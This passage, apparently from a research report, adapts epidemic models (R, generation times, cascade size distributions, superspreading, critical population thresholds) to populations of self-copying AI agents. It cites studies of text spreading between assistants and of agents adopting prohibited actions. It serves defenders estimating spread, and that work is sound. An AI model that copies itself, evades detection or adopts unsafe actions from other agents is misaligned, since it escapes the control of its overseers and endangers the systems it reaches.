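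The predictions failed because descendants came up much less often than expected. The researchers had predicted how often each new tool would come up by adding it alone to the original library, but in the real library it competed with all the other new tools. With Qwen3, the predicted appearances exceeded the places available. About 48 affected tools survived the first round, and each was predicted to come up in 18 tasks, which makes about 880 appearances. The 153 tasks had room for five tools each, or 765 places.

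For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, no descendant started running in any of the 765 tasks, so R for descendants was 0 whatever the copying rate. The growth factors of 0.46 and 0.50 in the table spread one sudden collapse over five rounds.

As with Claude and the Qwen replicas it installed, the founders' success affects how many descendants there are at the start, but not R.

The predicted values are also too high when a task brings up several affected tools, because the agent writes at most one new tool but the formula treats each of those tools as if it could produce its own. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a single parent for each new tool, which is reasonable only while affected tools are rare.

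### Uncertain parents

Many records will not show which unit produced a copy. For example, a new agent might appear on a host that both unit A and unit B could reach. If the modeller picks the wrong parent, the total number of offspring stays the same, so the average R over all recorded units does not change. But the error does change the estimated generation time and the apparent gap between prolific and unproductive units.

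*Share-Borne AI Virus* assigned each affected assistant to the author of the last suitable document it had read, or to a starting document. The document could be checked for 24 of these links, and it contained the text in 23. Of the assistants affected after the start, 90 per cent had not read any other document known to carry the text. This rule is probably reliable when most assistants have only one candidate source, but when there are several, always choosing the latest makes the estimated generation times too short.

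Researchers also underestimate intervals if they trace new units back to their parents in a growing population. Recently launched parents outnumber older ones, so short intervals are overrepresented among new births. If every launched copy behaves like A, half of its offspring arrive after 2 days and half after 6, a mean of 4 days. But among copies born on any one day, 68 per cent have a parent that launched 2 days earlier, and the mean interval is only 3.3 days. Using these shorter intervals with the correct growth rate gives an R of 1.77 instead of 2.

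*Estimation in emerging epidemics* examines this bias and two others: uncertainty about each case's parent, and dating cases from the start of symptoms instead of from infection. For AI agents, the equivalent dating error would be to date each copy from its detection instead of its launch. All three biases make the estimate of R too low when the growth rate is correct. In a simulation based on Ebola, the combined error could reach 23 per cent.

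### Missed copies

If R is estimated from the growth in the number of new copies, missing a constant share of them does not bias the estimate, because the share cancels out, as the estimator in *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* shows. Suppose the true number of new copies rises from 100 to 120 in one generation. If defenders find 20 per cent of them each time, they see a rise from 20 to 24 and correctly estimate R as 1.2. If detection improves to 40 per cent in the second generation, they see a rise from 20 to 48 and wrongly estimate R as 2.4.

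A count of offspring per parent is more sensitive to missing records. If the records miss each offspring with a probability of 30 per cent, the estimate of R is 30 per cent too low. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter* shows that the estimate of the dispersion parameter remains unbiased in this case. That estimate is too high if the records tend to omit units without offspring, which makes reproduction look more even than it is. Such omissions are likely for AI agents, because defenders have little reason to notice an agent that starts and stops without copying itself.

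Searching thoroughly after each discovery can also make estimates of R too high. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated an outbreak investigation that traces most of the cases in any cluster it finds. Large clusters are more likely to have at least one case noticed, so the investigation records most large clusters in full and misses many small ones. In their simulations, estimates of R were fairly reliable when the records included at least 80 per cent of cases.

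A missing unit in the middle of a family tree causes a different error. If the log had no entry for C, an investigator might recognise D as a relative of A and record it as A's child. A would still have two launched offspring, B and D, but the intervals would be 2 and 20 days, raising the mean generation time from 4 days to 11.

*Measuring the unknown* gives a way to estimate how many cases are missing from the records. If the records contain 60 per cent of all cases, and every case is equally likely to be recorded, about 60 per cent of recorded cases should have a parent who is also in the records. In simulations, the estimate was usually within 10 per cent of the true share, and it worked best with more than 100 investigated cases. For AI agents, the method could overestimate the share of cases recorded, because finding one copy often leads investigators directly to its parent or offspring.

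Gaps in the records may affect estimates of generation times less than they affect reconstructed family trees. In simulated dengue outbreaks, *Quantifying the spatial spread of dengue in a non-endemic Brazilian metropolis* recovered generation times to within 15 per cent if the records included at least half of all cases. Even then, the method reliably identified only a little over 60 per cent of the links between cases, and this fell to about 40 per cent when more cases were missing.

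### Unfinished follow-up

If a record ends too early, the estimates of both R and the generation time will be too low, because the record misses the slowest births. If the invented log had stopped on day 5, it would have shown A with one launched offspring after 2 days, instead of two after a mean of 4 days. Any record shorter than 20 days would miss C's derivative.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a set of smaller simulations that ended after 10 to 20 steps. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 of 69 chains of transmission were cut off, either because the run ended or because every assistant was already affected. The paper counted a chain as finished only if some assistants were still unaffected and more than three steps had passed since the chain last reached a new depth. The threshold was three steps because 90 per cent of the observed delays between hops were no longer than that.

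They then estimated the probability that a chain continues for another hop by dividing the number of continuations by the total number of continuations and genuine stops. Suppose ten chains each reach a third hop, giving 20 continuations after the first hop, and eight are cut off there. Only two chains have genuinely stopped, so the estimate is 20/22, or 0.91. Counting all ten as stopped would give 20/30, or 0.67.

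The researchers' own estimates ranged from 0.71 for Luna to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers counted a chain as continuing whether one assistant or five passed the text on, so these estimates are not reproduction numbers.

This correction requires knowing the longest plausible delay, but weight files may not have one. The third file in the log has no offspring so far, but its count could still rise unless somebody has deleted it.

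## What the critical threshold means for each unit

A small error in R matters most near 1, where it can turn a forecast of decline into one of growth. By the sign theorem, calling an event a birth instead of a change of state moves R closer to 1 or further from it but never across it, whereas leaving births out can move R across 1.

### Omitted births and wrong averages

In an invented example, every host carries four instances, and each instance reaches an average of 0.3 new hosts. One team records only launches on new hosts and finds 0.3 offspring per instance. A second team records only launches within hosts. Three of the four instances on each host are local births, so this team finds 0.75 offspring per instance. Either team might report that the population is dying out, but each instance leaves an average of 1.05 offspring across both kinds of launch, so the population is growing.

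If the rest of the model stays the same, leaving out births can lower R but cannot raise it. An incomplete count above 1 is therefore good evidence of growth, but one below 1 is little evidence of decline. In the fine-tuning example, counting only exact copies gave 0.7, although the full R was 1.1.

A modeller can also count every birth and still reach the wrong conclusion by averaging over the wrong thing. Ball and colleagues discuss an average for households of different sizes that can be below 1 even in a growing epidemic. In a hypothetical AI version, half of all arrivals land on hosts with room for one instance, and half land on hosts where nine more instances follow. Each instance again reaches 0.3 new hosts. The average instance has 0.3 offspring on a small host and 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 on a large one, and the mean of these two figures is 0.75. But ten in every eleven instances are on large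 hosts, so the average over all instances is 1.12. This is above 1, as is the average of 1.65 new hosts per host.

### Arrivals from outside

A population with R below 1 dies out only if nothing restarts it. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith study "stuttering chains", in which an infection arrives from outside, spreads to a few people and stops. Another arrival then starts the next chain. People who keep launching agents from a public weight file would produce the same pattern.

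In such a population, the long-run share of new units with a parent inside it equals R. If R is 0.9, nine in ten new agents are the offspring of other agents. The population would still disappear without the remaining tenth, though an observer could easily conclude that it sustains itself.

The average population is arrivals per day times the average lifetime, divided by 1 − R. With ten arrivals a day and lifetimes of five days (invented figures), the population settles at 250 if R is 0.8, at 500 if R is 0.9 and at 1,000 if R is 0.95. Halving arrivals would have the same effect as lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8.

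A rise in numbers is therefore weak evidence of a rise in R. Human cases of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo reportedly increased 20-fold after the late 1970s. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated an R of 0.30 for the early 1980s, which gives an average of 1.4 cases per chain. For a rise in R alone to explain a 20-fold increase, R would have to reach about 0.97, with an average of about 29 cases per chain. More frequent infections from animals could produce the same increase without longer chains. Comparing chain sizes can distinguish the two explanations.

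*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates how often an agent comes up with an unsafe strategy from how many other agents then adopt it. In the paper's tests of four model set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks where they resumed unsafe work already in progress. The tests covered a single adoption, not a chain, so they do not give a value for R, but they suggest that a low rate of new cases does not guarantee a low R.

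### Shared fate

The simplest branching process assumes that units stop independently. But copies of an agent may depend on the same account or machine, so a single event could remove them all.

De Lima and Machado (2026), in *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations*, analyse colonies that grow until a catastrophe strikes. In one of their examples, each member of a colony adds new members at rate λ, and the catastrophe arrives at rate θ. If the catastrophe removes everyone, each member adds an average of R = λ/θ others before it happens. The mean size of the colony when the catastrophe arrives is θ/(θ − λ), or 1/(1 − R). Copies that stop independently at rate θ also produce cascades with this mean total size.

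Very large cascades are far more likely with a shared shutdown than with independent stops. At an R of 0.8, both kinds of cascade have a mean of 5 units, and their chances of reaching at least 100 are similar, about 1 in 280 with a shared shutdown and 1 in 250 with independent stops. But the chance of reaching at least 1,000 is about 1 in 5,000 with a shared shutdown and only about 3 in a billion with independent stops. If the shared shutdown happens to come late, every copy keeps multiplying until then, whereas independent copies would have to avoid being stopped many separate times by chance.

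Whether the expected population grows and whether a cascade can survive normally have the same answer, but shared conditions can also make the answers differ. In an invented example, copies leave 1.4 offspring each in quiet conditions and 0.5 during a crackdown. Both conditions are equally likely, and each spell lasts two generations. After one spell, the population has multiplied by either 1.96 or 0.25, which average 1.105. The expected size therefore grows by about 10 per cent per spell, even though the average R is 0.95.

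Pausch, Garcia-Millan and Pruessner (2021), in *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one*, show this effect for populations whose extinction rate fluctuates over time. Populations tend to be larger during periods when the extinction rate is low, so a simple average over time gives those periods too little weight. The effect can be small. In one of the noisier settings they simulated, their formula gives a threshold R of about 0.98.

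Even so, the cascade in the invented example is certain to die out. De Lima and Machado explain that survival depends on the average of the logarithm of R, not the average of R itself. One quiet spell and one crackdown together multiply the population by 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49, so a typical population roughly halves with each such pair. The expected size grows only because a few populations have an unusually long run of quiet spells and become enormous before they collapse.

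### When success depends on population size

R can also be below 1 for a small population and above 1 for a larger population of the same agents. This is the central claim of Crawley and Tanaka, whose main model lets units collaborate on a single joint attempt to add more units. In each interval, the expected growth per existing unit is

κp(N) − μ,

where N is the number of units, p(N) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of units that a success adds per existing unit, and μ is the fraction of units lost. The population is expected to grow if p(N) is above μ/κ, which they call p_crit.

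To get a formula for p(N), they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. More units can explore more branches, but each further level of the tree costs several times as much work as the last. This gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate in a test with N_ref units, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra units help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

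N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

In their illustration, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a success rate of 0.10, while growth requires 0.20. With β = 0.035, N_crit is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. If units that survive an interval count as old units, R is p(N)/p_crit:

| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
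| 463 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 1.41 |

The laboratory would correctly report an R of 0.5, but this value applies only to populations of about 16.

The figure of 463 refers to whole systems. If each system consists of ten subagents and a modeller counts every subagent as a unit, the tested population becomes 160 and N_crit becomes 4,630. The threshold is still equivalent to 463 systems, because the formula depends on the population only through the ratio N/N_ref. Mixing the two counts can give the wrong result. A company running 3,000 subagents in 300 systems is below the threshold, but would seem far above it if 3,000 were compared with 463. A company with 600 systems is above the threshold, but would seem below it if 600 were compared with 4,630.

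Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not offer 463 as a prediction. They say it does not establish whether any current population is near such a threshold. The model assumes that computing power and other resources do not run short, and that units in larger populations are no more likely to be detected. κ must also be greater than μ, since otherwise the population cannot grow even if every attempt succeeds.

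There is little evidence about β either. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark and found values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. With the other numbers from the illustration, N_crit would be about 1,800 if β were 0.025 and 88 if it were 0.069. They treat the fits only as a consistency check, because each rests on three data points and the benchmark did not test whether agents could add units.

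The threshold also depends on how well units work together in large groups. If useful work grows more slowly than the population, N_crit rises to 1,714 in one variant of the model. If useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, N_crit is about 550, but with a β below about 0.026 there is no threshold and every population declines. If units in a large population get in each other's way, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 units. The paper recommends that laboratories increase population sizes gradually, measure how success rates change, and estimate the threshold again for each new generation of models.

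The threshold is harder to interpret because all units in this model succeed or fail together. For example, if κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1 (invented values that give the required p_crit of 0.2), a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At 463 units, one attempt in five succeeds, and the expected size stays constant. But one success and four failures leave 92 per cent of the original population. A typical population stays the same size only if the success rate is about 0.24, which would take about 1,900 units.

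Arrivals from outside have the opposite effect. With the same invented values, a population below the threshold is expected to lose at most about 2.4 more units per interval than it adds. If people launched three extra units in each interval, the expected population would pass 463 from any starting size, and could then keep growing without further launches. Somebody who assumed that R stayed at 0.5 would expect the population to settle at 60.

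### The size of a cascade below the threshold

If R is constant and below 1, and units reproduce independently, every cascade ends. It may still do a lot of damage first, so its total size matters. A founder leaves R offspring on average, R² grandchildren and so on, and the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

This average depends only on R. *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events* (2021) likewise notes that the average course of an outbreak is the same for all offspring distributions with the same mean. However, the chance of an unusually large cascade depends on the whole distribution.

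The standard example is a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of births when there are many independent opportunities, each with a small chance of success. A cascade that ends with exactly n units must have produced n − 1 offspring, since every unit except the founder is another unit's offspring. The total number of offspring of n units is also Poisson, with mean Rn, so the probability that it equals n − 1 is e^(−Rn)(Rn)^(n−1)/(n − 1)!.

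That probability includes cases in which the cascade would have ended before reaching n units. If we write the n offspring counts around a circle, exactly one of the n possible starting points gives a cascade that lasts until the final unit. We therefore divide by n:

P(n) = e^(−Rn)(Rn)^(n−1)/n!

This is the Borel distribution. For large n, P(n) is approximately proportional to n^(−3/2) × e^(−n/m), where

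m = 1/(R − 1 − ln R).

The tail scale, m, is the number of extra units over which the exponential factor is divided by about 2.7. It grows much faster than the mean as R approaches 1. When R increases from 0.8 to 0.95, the mean rises from 5 to 20, while the tail scale rises from 43 to 773.

At R = 1, the distribution of cascade sizes loses its exponential factor and becomes a pure power law, as *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) shows for a related process. Every cascade still ends, but about 1 in 40 reaches at least 1,000 units if the number of offspring per unit follows a Poisson distribution.

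### Counting the same cascades by host and by instance

If each host again carries exactly four instances, but each instance reaches an average of only 0.2 new hosts, with a Poisson distribution (invented figures), then each host leads to an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new hosts. The mean cascade is therefore 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 hosts, or 20 instances.

When instances are the unit, each has an average of 0.2 offspring on new hosts and 0.75 on the same host, or 0.95 in total. The mean cascade is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 instances, the same as before. The formula works because 0.95 is an average over all the instances in a cascade, and 20 instances have 19 offspring between them. The individual reproduction number, which attributes all local births to the arrival, is 0.88 here. Using it in the same formula would give a mean of about 8, which is wrong because arrivals and later instances have different numbers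 of offspring.

A modeller who treats instances as independent can greatly overestimate the chance of a large cascade. Host counts follow a Borel distribution with R = 0.8, so the tail scale is 43 hosts, or about 170 instances. If the modeller instead uses R = 0.95 for instances and assumes that they have independent Poisson offspring, the tail scale comes out at about 770 instances. The modeller would then estimate the chance of a cascade with at least 1,000 instances at about 1 in 660, when the true chance is about 1 in 70,000.

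The reason is that every host in this example has exactly three local births. Near the threshold, the tail scale is approximately 2σ²/(1 − R)², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.95 also has variance 0.95, which gives a tail scale of 2 × 0.95/0.05² = 760. In this example, local births add 0.75 to the mean but nothing to the variation between cascades. Only the births on new hosts vary, with a variance of 0.2 per instance, which gives a tail scale of 2 × 0.2/0.05² = 160. Both results are close to the exact figures.

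The Poisson assumption also gives the wrong sizes for small cascades. Every host has four instances, and 45 per cent of cascades end with the first host and its four instances, but the assumption implies that 39 per cent consist of a single instance.

### The effect of superspreading

In the example so far, all hosts have the same expected number of offspring. If a few hosts produce most of the offspring, both very small and very large cascades become more common. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found this pattern, along with fewer medium-sized chains, when they fitted monkeypox data with a negative binomial distribution, which has a dispersion parameter k as well as a mean.

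*Application of Mathematical Modeling in Prediction of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics* gives an exact formula for cascade sizes under this distribution. The tail scale that follows from it is

m = 1/[(k + 1) ln((k + R)/(k + 1)) − ln R].

With R still at 0.8 and an invented k of 0.5, similar to the more uneven values measured in the simulated assistants, the results for the four-instance hosts are:

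| Offspring distribution | Mean cascade | Cascades confined to one host | Tail scale | Chance of at least 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 20 instances | 45% | about 170 instances | about 1 in 70,000 |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.5 | 20 instances | 62% | about 470 instances | about 1 in 1,700 |

If people started 1,000 of these cascades a year, a cascade of at least 1,000 instances would occur about once every 70 years in the first case and about once every two years in the second. Anyone who looked only at typical cascades would probably think the second population was safer, because more of its cascades stop at the first host.

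The choice of distribution also affects how large a chain must be before investigators should worry. With the monkeypox estimates, there is a 95 per cent chance that the largest of 100 chains has fewer than 17 cases. Assuming Poisson offspring lowers this cutoff to 10, so a chain of 12 would look like a sign that R had risen. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that the Poisson assumption would lead to about five times as many investigations when the cutoff is meant to flag only 1 chain in 1,000.

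In a small population, one founder can account for almost all of the spread. In one group of assistants running Kimi-K2.6, *Share-Borne AI Virus* traced 20 of the 23 affected assistants to a single early one. The paper suggests that checking what the most widely read assistants write could prevent a disproportionate share of the spread.

These calculations assume that prolific parents do not have unusually prolific offspring. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel, 2025) drops this assumption. Its parameter δ measures how closely a unit's expected number of offspring resembles its parent's, with 0 meaning no resemblance. In simulations with an average of 0.9 offspring and k = 1, raising δ from 0 to 0.08 increased the size of a 1-in-100 outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000.

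With enough resemblance, an outbreak can grow without limit even though the average individual has fewer than one offspring. If ν is that average, this becomes possible when δ is above

(1 − ν)/(1 − ν + 1/k).

For ν = 0.9 and k = 1, the border is about 0.09. This is because prolific parents have more offspring, so most units have an unusually prolific parent and, through resemblance, inherit some of that advantage. The threshold is still R = 1, but 0.9 is an average over everyone who could become infected, whereas R has to give more weight to the types that occur more often in a growing outbreak. Treating 0.9 as R is the same error as averaging over small and large hosts equally.

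Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel estimated δ from 47 records of who infected whom and found a median of 0.126, but caution that the records are not a representative sample. For AI agents, some resemblance seems likely, because an agent on a well-connected server with broad permissions may be able to reach others like it.

### Inferring R from the sizes of cascades

Researchers can also estimate R from the sizes of cascades. Turk, Bachmann and colleagues (2017) did this in *Assessing the danger of self-sustained HIV epidemics in heterosexuals* to find out how close HIV was to sustaining itself among heterosexuals in Switzerland. Most chains of transmission in this group began with an infection from abroad or from another group. The researchers identified 3,100 chains from the genetic sequences of the virus. Of these, 2,659 (86 per cent) had only one recorded patient, and the largest had nine.

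The chains contained 3,698 patients, so the simplest estimate of R is 598/3,698, or 0.16. But the researchers estimated that their data included only about 35 per cent of infections, which makes chains look shorter than they are. Allowing for the missing cases raises the estimate to 0.33.

Many founders had also caught HIV abroad and spent part of their infectious period there before arriving. Turk and colleagues assumed that these founders caused only 35 per cent as many infections in Switzerland as other patients, which raised R to 0.44 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.46). Even with a more cautious assumption of 25 per cent, R was only 0.47, and it was significantly below 1 for every subtype of the virus. *Estimating the potential to prevent locally acquired HIV infections* (2022) takes a similar approach for Amsterdam, using a negative binomial distribution.

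The two corrections would matter at least as much for AI agents, because defenders would miss many copies and founders that people launch deliberately may reproduce more or less than their descendants. Separate chains would probably be harder to recognise than they are for HIV, which mutates as it spreads and so lets researchers tell one chain from another. Exact copies of a weight file are identical whichever founder they came from. Turk and colleagues note that mistaking two chains for one makes the estimate of R too high. That error was acceptable in their study because their estimate was still well below 1, but it could cause a false alarm about a population whose R is closer to the threshold.
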